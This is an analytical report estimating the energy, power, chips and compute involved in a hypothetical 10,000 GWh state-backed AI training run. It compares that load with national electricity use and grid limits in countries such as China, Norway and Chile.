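# Could a State Power a 10,000 GWh AI Training Run?

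## What 10,000 gigawatt-hours means for a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model starts as an enormous set of numbers, called weights. Computers feed it data (mostly text, for a chatbot), measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating this until the predictions are good. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. A run of 10,000 GWh would take about 32 times as much. Whether a government could power one depends on how quickly it has to deliver the energy, which sites and chips need it, who pays, and who gives the orders.

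### Why a run ties up so many chips

Researchers measure a training run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Recent runs at the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the day, take around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, that would take about 400 million years, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. AI chips, made by Nvidia, Huawei and others, are vastly faster, but a run still needs many of them. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million hours of work on the H100, an Nvidia chip that also serves as a unit of computing capacity, the H100-equivalent. That is about 28,000 years on one H100, or a little over 100 days on 100,000 of them.

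All the chips adjust one shared set of weights and have to synchronise frequently, so the developer cannot give each chip its own data and combine the results at the end. The cluster works as a single machine, under heavy load, for as long as the run lasts. *From Chips to Grids*, a paper from the European think tank interface, likens a cluster of 100 to 300 megawatts to an electricity-intensive industrial plant.

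Inference, which means answering users' questions with a finished model, puts a different load on the grid than training does. The load rises and falls with users' habits, and an operator can spread it over many sites. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that training servers average 80% of their maximum over a year, while inference servers reach only 20% by 2030. These figures rest on little measured data, but training servers clearly run closer to their maximum than inference servers do.

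The 10,000 GWh covers only the final training run. Before that run, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. A state that follows other developers might need fewer experiments, though Z.ai was well behind the frontier and its share was still close to OpenAI's. If energy use roughly follows spending, a government starting from scratch could need several times as much energy for this earlier work as for the final run.

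### Energy and power

A gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment. A gigawatt-hour measures energy, and equals the amount used by drawing one gigawatt for one hour. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, calls mixing up kilowatts and kilowatt-hours the most persistent confusion around the unit, and it is easy to find in coverage of AI. Mezha's news report *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* gives the consumption of xAI's data centres as "hundreds of millions of kW". The intended unit was presumably the kilowatt-hour, since hundreds of millions of kilowatts is hundreds of gigawatts, and all US power plants have a combined capacity of about 1,300 GW.

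Companies add to the confusion by quoting their computing capacity in gigawatts. OpenAI reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Calculating energy use from these figures also requires a length of time. Running continuously at 1.9 GW, OpenAI's whole fleet would have needed about 219 days to use 10,000 GWh.

The phrase "gigawatt-hour scale", which turns up in discussions of giant training runs, is misleading because a gigawatt-hour is far too small. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021) estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, or about 1.3 GWh, so developers passed one gigawatt-hour years ago. Ten thousand gigawatt-hours is ten terawatt-hours (TWh), nearly 7,800 times the GPT-3 figure.

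### The same energy over a month or a year

Patterson and colleagues calculate the energy a training run uses by multiplying its length in hours, the number of chips, the average power per chip, and a factor for the building's energy overhead. For a fixed amount of energy and the same type of chip, a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips and half the power.

| Length of the run | Average power for 10,000 GWh | Peak power, if the average is three quarters of the peak |
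|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 1.14 GW | 1.5 GW |
| 270 days | 1.5 GW | 2.1 GW |
| 180 days | 2.3 GW | 3.1 GW |
| 100 days | 4.2 GW | 5.6 GW |
| 30 days | 13.9 GW | 18.5 GW |

The last column matters to whoever builds the grid connection, which has to carry the peak. Epoch AI used the three-quarters ratio for Grok 4, and other clusters will differ somewhat.

The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of around 7 GW, as Ostrovsky notes. A year-long run would use about a sixth of that. A 30-day run would need twice the plant's capacity and more than twelve times as many chips as the year-long run. Spreading the run over a longer period would therefore help a government short of power, but developers choose shorter runs for reasons that partly apply to governments too.

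*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives the basic argument for how long a developer with a fixed budget and deadline should train. Starting earlier gives the run more time, but starting later gives it better chips and methods. If the useful computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate *g* per year, a run of length *L* that ends on the deadline achieves an amount proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. With better chips as the only improvement, Sevilla and colleagues put *g* at 0.281, which gives a best length of about 3.6 years.

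Better algorithms greatly shorten the best length for a training run. In a later update, Epoch AI puts improvement at threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold a year for the price-performance of chips. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length falls to 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Anyone who trains for longer can expect a rival to start later, spend the same money and finish on the same day with a better model.

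Actual runs have been shorter still. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, wrote with Epoch AI, lists 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, 90 days for Meta's Llama 405B and perhaps 120 for Grok 3. Falcon-180B had the longest disclosed run among recent large models, at 180 days. Companies want to release new models every few months, and long runs also give hardware more time to break. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for an earlier model, OPT, whose engineers could not keep 128 servers training for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair.

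It is unclear how well the formula describes real decisions. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked it against past runs. Their lengths fell within all but the shortest of the proposed limits, but the data did not support the underlying account of how developers choose run lengths. Epoch replied by defending the argument as an upper bound and agreeing that other considerations also determine how long a run lasts. The formula seems sound as an upper bound, but much less so as a prediction of what any given developer will do.

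A government with no product to launch could exceed the ceiling on run length, but it would get less out of the same energy. If two 10,000 GWh runs finish on the same day, one after a year and the other after 100 days, the year-long run starts 265 days earlier. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the developer cannot update them midway, the longer run uses methods about 2.2 times less efficient. Its 10,000 GWh then achieves roughly what 4,500 GWh would achieve in the shorter run, even before accounting for its older chips. Some states might accept that to need only 1.1 GW instead of 4.2 GW. The 100-day figure is the closest to what leading developers do.

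### What a site has to supply

IT power is the power that the computers draw, and facility power is the draw of the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for American facilities serving AI in 2024, while Epoch AI uses 1.4. They differ mostly because the lower figure is based on energy use over a year, which is useful for estimating an electricity bill, while the higher one is for a site at maximum load, which is useful for sizing a grid connection. A "1 GW data centre" may refer to either kind of power, and a site with 1 GW of IT power could need a 1.4 GW connection. The 10,000 GWh is facility energy, as is the 310 GWh for Grok 4. AI chips account for only about 40% of a site's peak draw, because memory, networking and other equipment in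 and around the servers also take a large share.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. EPRI puts it at 30–40% for typical runs. The 80% that Smith and colleagues assume for training servers instead measures how heavily a server is used over a year, counting idle time. A chip running at a third of its peak arithmetic speed still draws most of its peak power, so two states could use the same 10,000 GWh and get quite different amounts of training.

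Firm power is electricity that a supplier commits to deliver at every hour, even in bad conditions; the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Glossary of Electric Terms* gives the standard definition. Solar farms could generate 10,000 GWh over a year and still leave a cluster without electricity every night, and today's battery systems run down after a few hours. A developer can pause a run, save the weights and resume later, but each pause leaves very expensive chips idle and delays the finish. The need for firm power is therefore more economic than physical, so a government willing to wait has a little flexibility.

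Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before shipping the most capable chips to certain countries. The US Commerce Department has tightened these controls in steps since October 2022 to limit the computing available to Chinese companies. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have also needed a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

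### Which governments count, and the five tests

A government can be involved in a training run in three ways. It can build, meaning that a ministry, laboratory or state company owns the data centre and operates the run. It can commission, paying or ordering a private company to carry out the run on the company's own machines. Or it can host, offering land, electricity and permits to a company that then trains whatever it likes. A run is a national project if the government builds or commissions it, but not if the government only hosts it. Hosting does still show that the country can find the power and attract the chips.

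China's Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, which Columbia Business School describes as a state-led model, moves data centres inland, away from the major cities. This shows that the government has real authority over where computing happens, but not that it decides what each machine computes.

A state would have to pass five tests to carry out the run, and doing well on one does little to help with the others. For example, a country might have 10,000 GWh to spare each year, spread across thousands of substations, but no single site that could draw 4 GW.

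1. Yearly energy: can the country generate or import another 10,000 GWh without cutting off other users?
2. Power at usable sites: can it deliver 4.2 GW of firm power for 100 days, or less for longer, to places that have data centres or could soon have them?
3. Chips: can it buy or make enough of them, with whatever export licences that takes, and keep them running?
4. Money: can it pay for the chips and the buildings? The electricity is a small cost beside the hardware.
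5. Authority: can it direct all of this to one run for months on end, even when the companies that own the machines have paying customers waiting?

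## How much training 10,000 gigawatt-hours buys

A 10,000 GWh training run could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the efficiency that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. That is about 17 times the compute of the largest training run on record. The true figure could be between about 1 and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, depending mostly on which chips the developer uses and the numerical precision of the training arithmetic.

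### Operations per joule

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second, and a gigawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10¹² joules. The energy a run needs is:

energy = operations ÷ operations per joule

The second term has to describe the whole site rather than the chip alone, so it takes in utilisation and overheads:

operations per joule = (chip's peak speed × utilisation) ÷ (chip's rated power × server overhead × building overhead × average load)

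Peak speed is measured in operations per second and rated power in watts. Average load is the site's average power draw as a share of its peak draw.

Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training energy from the H100's rated power of 700 watts. It multiplies this by 2.03 for the other equipment in and around the servers, such as network switches, and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses. That gives 1,705 watts per chip at full load, or about 1,280 watts at an average load of three quarters. Multiplying by 246 million chip-hours gives roughly 315 GWh, which matches Epoch AI's 310 GWh apart from rounding.

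The run used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since 310 GWh is 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules, xAI got about 4.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At the same rate, 10,000 GWh, or 3.6 × 10¹⁶ joules, is enough for 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

If xAI trained with 16-bit numbers, the usual format until recently, these figures imply a utilisation of about 57%, well above the usual 30–40%. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so the chips could have done about 8.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million hours, compared with the estimated total of 5 × 10²⁶. xAI may have done part of the training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, or one of the two estimates may be off. Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. With 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of 35%, H100s would do only 2.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, and 10,000 GWh would be enough for about 1.0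 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### Newer chips and the largest run so far

The largest training run with a public compute estimate produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data lists it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). At Grok 4's efficiency, that would take a little under 600 GWh. OpenAI probably used newer chips than xAI did, so the real figure may well be lower.

Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, is more than twice as fast and is rated at 1,000 watts, 300 more than the H100. EPRI puts the gain in operations per joule at 62%. The 25-fold gain that Nvidia has advertised applies to particular kinds of inference and has little bearing on a large training run.

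Lower precision also helps. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the operations per joule in theory, but the practical gain may be smaller, because coarser numbers can make training less effective and utilisation may fall. The switch is already well under way. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model partly in 8-bit. Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, run 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on LessWrong. That speed difference gives anyone training on Rubin a strong reason to use 8-bit.

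| Chips and number format | Operations per joule | 10,000 GWh buys | Energy for a run of GPT-6 Astra's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 970 GWh |
| Grok 4, as estimated | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 580 GWh |
| B200, 16-bit | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 600 GWh |
| H100, 8-bit | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 480 GWh |
| B200, 8-bit | 8.8 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 300 GWh |

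Every row except Grok 4's assumes 35% utilisation and the same overheads as Grok 4's site. The 8-bit rows also assume the full doubling, so they are somewhat optimistic. A state that had to use Chinese chips would mostly get less training than the B200 rows show.

Another calculation gives a result in the same range. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, estimates that 300 megawatts of late-2025 chips could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation. Three months at 300 megawatts is about 650 GWh. At that rate, 10,000 GWh would be enough for 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

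FLOP totals are a slightly unreliable measure of a training run's size, because an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one despite being less precise. Developers rarely disclose which format they used, so a factor of two between published estimates could mean very little, but a factor of 17 is too large for number formats to explain. A run of 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be far larger than any known run, but only about a twelfth of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that some analysts have considered for an American national project.

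If the energy efficiency of chips keeps improving at its historical rate of 26–40% a year, a 10,000 GWh training run in 2030 will perform 2.5 to 3.8 times as many operations as one in 2026.

### When a run might reach this size

In August 2025 EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the power that the largest training runs would need by 2030, using three trends:

- Training compute, meaning the number of operations in a run, grows 4–5 times a year. The central estimate is 4.2.
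- Chips become 26–40% more energy-efficient each year. The forecast itself uses 33–52%, with the upper figure allowing for a switch to 8-bit training.
- Runs get 10–20% longer each year, down from 26–50% in the past.

Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and run length gives power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would draw 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

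Annual growth in energy per training run equals compute growth divided by efficiency growth, regardless of how long the run lasts. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves by 40%, energy per run grows 2.9 times a year. With fivefold compute growth and a 26% efficiency gain, it grows 4 times a year. A 10,000 GWh run would use 32 times as much energy as training Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Reaching that level would take a little over three years if energy per run grew threefold a year, or two and a half years if it grew fourfold. On these trends, somebody would release a 10,000 GWh model in 2028.

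The forecast for 2030 is well above 10,000 GWh. If the length of training runs grows by 15% a year, a run in 2030 would last 200 days. Assuming average power is three quarters of the peak, that run would use about 14,000 GWh with a 4 GW peak and 58,000 GWh with a 16 GW peak.

The forecast extrapolates past growth and does not model whether anyone could supply the power. EPRI doubts that growth in the higher part of its range is achievable, and expects compute growth to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s", partly because a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by then. The three trends also affect one another. If chips improve faster than expected, developers may train larger models instead of saving electricity.

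So far, growth has been much slower than forecast. GPT-6 Astra came out 14 months after Grok 4. At the forecast rate of 4.2 times a year, the largest run should by then have reached about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a third of that and only 1.9 times the estimate for Grok 4, which implies growth of 1.7 times a year. The rate is the same when measured from Grok 3, which EPRI puts at roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. If efficiency improved by a third a year over this period, energy per run grew by only about 30% a year. At that pace, no run would reach 10,000 GWh until the late 2030s.

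Two or three uncertain estimates are weak evidence for that conclusion. The slowdown looks milder over a longer period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra, the largest run grew about threefold a year, compared with the 4.3-fold annual growth that Our World in Data reports for notable models since 2010. About half of the notable models in its data have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. A run larger than GPT-6 Astra's may already have happened without outsiders being able to estimate its size.

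Nesov expects something in between. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the leading model of 2031 will use only 11 times as much compute as the leading model of 2028 in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. That is growth of about 2.2 times a year. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 930 GWh at Grok 4's efficiency. If compute then grew 2.2 times a year, energy per run would grow 1.6 to 1.8 times a year after efficiency gains and pass 10,000 GWh in 2031 or 2032.

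If the faster growth resumed from GPT-6 Astra's level, training runs would reach 10,000 GWh around 2029. The early 2030s seem a better guess for when a company would do a run that size for its own reasons. A government that wanted one sooner would be going well beyond what the leading companies have so far found worth doing.

### Whether a run this large is worth doing

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate how much computing goes into the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and a number of them took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. At Grok 4's efficiency, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes 62 GWh, so 10,000 GWh would power about 160 of them.

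Anthropic expected otherwise. In early 2025 it told the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most of its new models still used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, though they were far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan still thinks computing may be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and further training all need it. But the link between the size of a single run and the quality of the model has weakened.

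Outside estimates of algorithmic progress are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts many models on a common scale of capability and separates the gains due to more training compute from those due to better software. It finds that developers need about one-sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. If that continues, a model that takes 10,000 GWh to train today would take about 1,700 GWh in a year and 280 GWh in two years, even on the same chips. Under the older estimate of threefold progress a year, it would still take only 1,100 GWh in two years.

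Data from OpenAI are broadly consistent with this. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The largest known training run grew unusually slowly over much the same period, so something other than size must account for much of the improvement. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and scores on general tests of capability did not speed up to match, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes. Nobody has yet convincingly explained this gap between the loss and the test scores.

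How much this matters to a government depends on its goal. If it would be content to have today's best capabilities in 2028, it can wait and save most of the electricity. If it wants to lead, it still needs a large run, because its rivals have better algorithms too, and whoever combines those algorithms with a larger run should lead. History suggests that better algorithms won't reduce demand for large runs. EPRI points out that they have not slowed the growth of training compute in the past. When DeepSeek matched a leading American model using about a tenth of the computing, every large American cloud company responded by raising its planned spending on AI.

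Anthropic's disclosure also does not rule out much larger runs. McCandlish said "most" of the year's models, and Anthropic has not published figures for the others. In the LessWrong discussion that backslashN started, Nesov notes that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and suggests 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5. Earlier outside guesses for Mythos were as high as about 10²⁷. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, Anthropic's figures are a poor guide to its competitors' figures, and an even poorer guide to those of a new government laboratory.

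Better algorithms don't remove the need for scale in the most capable models either. Nesov argues that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and going beyond it takes more. That seems right, but it supports runs only a few times larger than today's, and 10,000 GWh would power a considerably larger one.

### What would fill the run

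A 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP run would also need training data, which is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). By a standard approximation, the number of operations in pretraining is six times the number of tokens multiplied by the number of active weights, which are the weights the model uses on each token. Modern models typically use only a fraction of their weights on any one token. For such models, Nesov guesses that the best ratio is about 60 training tokens per active weight. At that ratio, the run would suit a model with nearly 7 trillion active weights, about 15 times Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, and would use 400 trillion tokens.

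There probably isn't enough good text. EPRI cites research suggesting that human writing can sustain several more years of growth, with video, images and audio available after that. Nesov is more pessimistic, and expects the leading model of 2031 to have only a fifteenth of the data it could use. Developers can repeat data or generate it artificially, but the returns are less certain than when they could always add more text.

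The computing could also go to reinforcement learning, a second stage of training. The model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, and a program or another model scores the results. The computers then adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model produces its own training material, the supply of human text matters much less.

This stage has produced large gains without any improvement in pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as using an order of magnitude more compute than earlier models, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Similarly, Radar Digital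 reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises this as a problem for slowing AI down by limiting pretraining loss, because that loss doesn't reflect anything that happens in reinforcement learning. A developer facing such a limit would have a strong incentive to move its computing into reinforcement learning, and a government with a huge supply of electricity but too little text would have a similar one.

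It is unclear whether reinforcement learning could make good use of 10,000 GWh. OpenAI has reported that its reasoning models keep improving with more of this training, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it may eventually need millions of chips. But as backslashN points out, the 10²⁶ FLOP in McCandlish's statement includes reinforcement learning, so in 2026 Anthropic was training most of its models, through both stages, with a small fraction of the computation that 10,000 GWh could power. The evidence shows that reinforcement learning is valuable at today's scale, but nobody has shown publicly that it would still be worthwhile at a hundred times that scale.

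It also does less arithmetic per joule. Much of the work is generating attempts one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time drawing power while it waits for data from memory. A run that used most of its energy this way would probably fall well short of 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The companies that could afford much larger runs use most of their computing for other things. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about a fifth of the $490 million estimated for Grok 4, that would have paid for around a hundred runs. Some of the money went to serving customers, but a great deal must have gone to research. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference.

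A state with 10,000 GWh to use for AI would therefore have good reason not to put it all into one run. If it divided its electricity the way OpenAI divided its research spending, with 9.6% going to final training runs, about 960 GWh would go to the final run and the rest to the work before it. At Grok 4's efficiency, 960 GWh would provide 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still 1.6 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. At the same ratio, a final run of 10,000 GWh would require more than 100,000 GWh in total.

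## The run compared with national electricity use

The world used about 31,700 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. A run of 10,000 GWh, or 10 TWh, would have used about 0.03% of that, and it would barely change the yearly totals of most large countries. The power demand would be harder to meet. A cluster that used the same energy in 100 days would need 4.2 GW continuously, about twice Iceland's average consumption and more than a quarter of Norway's.

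### Shares of energy and of load

The national totals below come from *Yearly Electricity Data*, a free dataset from the energy think tank Ember. They are for 2025, except those for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, North Korea and Iceland, which are for 2024. A country's average load is its yearly use divided by the 8,760 hours in a year.

| Country | Yearly use (TWh) | 10 TWh as a share of yearly use | Average load (GW) | 4.2 GW as a share of average load |
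|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,560 | 0.09% | 1,206 | 0.35% |
| United States | 4,536 | 0.22% | 518 | 0.80% |
| India | 2,083 | 0.48% | 238 | 1.8% |
| Russia | 1,176 | 0.85% | 134 | 3.1% |
| Japan | 1,030 | 0.97% | 118 | 3.5% |
| South Korea | 625 | 1.6% | 71 | 5.8% |
| Germany | 520 | 1.9% | 59 | 7.0% |
| France | 477 | 2.1% | 55 | 7.6% |
| Saudi Arabia | 455 | 2.2% | 52 | 8.0% |
| Iran | 396 | 2.5% | 45 | 9.2% |
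| United Kingdom | 321 | 3.1% | 37 | 11% |
| United Arab Emirates | 177 | 5.6% | 20 | 21% |
| Norway | 138 | 7.3% | 16 | 27% |
| North Korea | 27 | 37% | 3.1 | 135% |
| Iceland | 19 | 52% | 2.2 | 192% |

For a 100-day run, the load share is 3.65 times the energy share, because a year is 3.65 times as long. If the run lasted a full year, the two shares would be equal, and Norway's load share would fall from 27% to 7%. But the longer run would have to use older algorithms and would get less training out of the same energy.

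It is hard to say what share of national electricity use is too much, but ordinary growth is one yardstick. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) reports that world demand rose by an average of 2.7% a year from 2015 to 2024, so a new load worth 5% of national use equals about two years of growth at that rate. With the limit at 5%, 24 countries and territories pass on energy, including all those in the table down to the United Kingdom. Only six pass on power for a 100-day run: China, the United States, India, Russia, Japan and Brazil. The 5% limit is arbitrary, but a 10% limit gives a similar pattern, with 37 passing on energy and 13 on power.

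For the biggest countries, the run's energy is small even compared with yearly changes in electricity demand. China's demand grew by 503 TWh in 2025, or about 10 TWh a week. The United States takes four weeks to add 10 TWh, and Japan takes about nine months. Russia's demand fell by 17 TWh, and Fulghum and colleagues attribute 12 TWh of the fall, more than the run would use, to a mild winter.

National totals also depend on what statisticians count. Ember's figures include the electricity that power stations use themselves and the losses on the grid. China's official total for 2025 is slightly lower than Ember's, at 10,368 TWh, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts net demand and gets just over 9,500 TWh in *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.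 The IEA's figure is lower than Ember's by about a hundred times the size of the run, but using it only raises the run's share of Chinese consumption from 0.09% to 0.11%.

These figures cover only the final run. A government that also ran the earlier experiments, in the same proportion to its final run as OpenAI, would need more than 100 TWh. That is a little over 2% of the United States' yearly electricity use, but 20% of Germany's and about a third of the United Kingdom's. The energy alone would make a complete programme a serious undertaking for a large European country, although it could spread the earlier experiments over several years.

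### Peaks, reserves and wires

A country with a low load share may still not have the power to spare. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, so utilities build for the highest demand of the year, which may come on a hot afternoon or a cold winter evening. They also keep a reserve in case a large power station or line fails. A country could easily have 4 GW to spare in April and nothing in January. Every figure in the table's last column would also be a third higher if it were based on the cluster's own peak of 5.6 GW.

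Because extreme peaks are rare, much generating capacity sits idle for most of the year. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of Rock Springs, a gas plant in Maryland that produces only 2% of what it could in a year and has about 800 MW to spare. It also cites a 2025 estimate by Norris and colleagues that American grids could take on 76 GW of new data centres if these cut their consumption during the roughly 22 hours of highest demand each year.

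That 76 GW is 18 times what the 100-day run needs, and training suits the arrangement better than most industries do because the developer can pause it. A government could fit the whole run between the winter and summer peaks, though plant owners prefer to do maintenance then. I would not count on the full 76 GW, because a plant built to run for a few days a year may lack the fuel supply or permits to run for 100 days, and the spare capacity is scattered across the country.

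Getting the power to one place is a separate problem. According to Epoch AI, the highest-capacity alternating-current corridors in the United States use two 765-kilovolt circuits and carry 6–7 GW over long distances. A cluster with a 5.6 GW peak would use most of a corridor's capacity and would need a second route in case the first failed. Some direct-current lines elsewhere, including in China, carry more than 10 GW. John Ketchum, the chief executive of the American utility NextEra, has said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

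A government needs less transmission if it builds the cluster next to a large power station, but the cluster then depends heavily on that station. If the station fails, the rest of the grid has to make up the loss or the cluster has to stop.

A sudden disconnection would also strain the grid. If a fault cut off a 4.2 GW cluster, the grid would have 4.2 GW too much generation, and other power stations would have to reduce their output within seconds. The cluster's share of average national load is a useful guide to this risk. That share would be about a third of 1% in China and more than 25% in Norway. Norway's connections to its neighbours would absorb part of the shock, but no careful operator would want to rely on them for a single customer of that size.

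### Chile's surplus

Chile wastes terawatt-hours of electricity every year but still has little firm power to offer. It gets a quarter of its electricity from solar panels, which on sunny days produce more than the grid can use or carry. Operators then switch off some of the generation, which is known as curtailment. Chile curtailed about 6 TWh of solar and wind power in 2025, based on figures from Fulghum and colleagues. On paper, that would cover 60% of the run.

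Suppose, generously, that the surplus came in equal amounts every day, within eight hours of daylight. Spread over the year, 6 TWh could supply a constant load of about 0.7 GW. To keep that load running for the other 16 hours, Chile would have to store 11 GWh each day. Its grid batteries had a total capacity of 7.6 GWh in 2025, and their owners were already using them to store solar power for the evening.

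Supplying the full 10 TWh would be harder still. A year-long run at 1.14 GW uses 18 GWh in 16 hours, and a 100-day run at 4.2 GW uses 67 GWh, nearly nine times what Chile's batteries could hold. The shorter run would also have only 100 days' worth of surplus, or about 1.6 TWh, so Chile's firm generation would have to supply the remaining 8.4 TWh.

Batteries could solve part of this by making the surplus available at night. Their cost fell by 45% in 2025, and the world installed about 250 GWh that year, so another 11 GWh is easily achievable. They would help much less during a cloudy week and would move almost no power from spring to winter, because a battery that charges and discharges once a season costs as much as one that does so every day but delivers a tiny fraction of the energy.

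Reservoirs can store energy for months, which makes a hydropower surplus much more reliable. Norway's hydropower plants generated 145.1 TWh in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), about 7 TWh more than the country used, without counting wind power. But they generated only 125.3 TWh in 2019. The difference is about twice the energy of the run, so a government that planned around a wet year could have to import power or cut off the cluster in a dry one. Drought also reduced hydropower generation elsewhere in 2025, by 25 TWh in Brazil and 17 TWh in Turkey.

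### Other large users of electricity

Data centres already use far more electricity than this run would. The IEA puts their worldwide consumption at about 485 TWh in 2025, and Fulghum and colleagues cite an IEA forecast of around 950 TWh for 2030. The run would use 2% of the 2025 figure and 1% of the 2030 one. Because it would last only 100 days, it would add nearly 8% to data centres' average 2025 power demand of 55 GW while it was under way.

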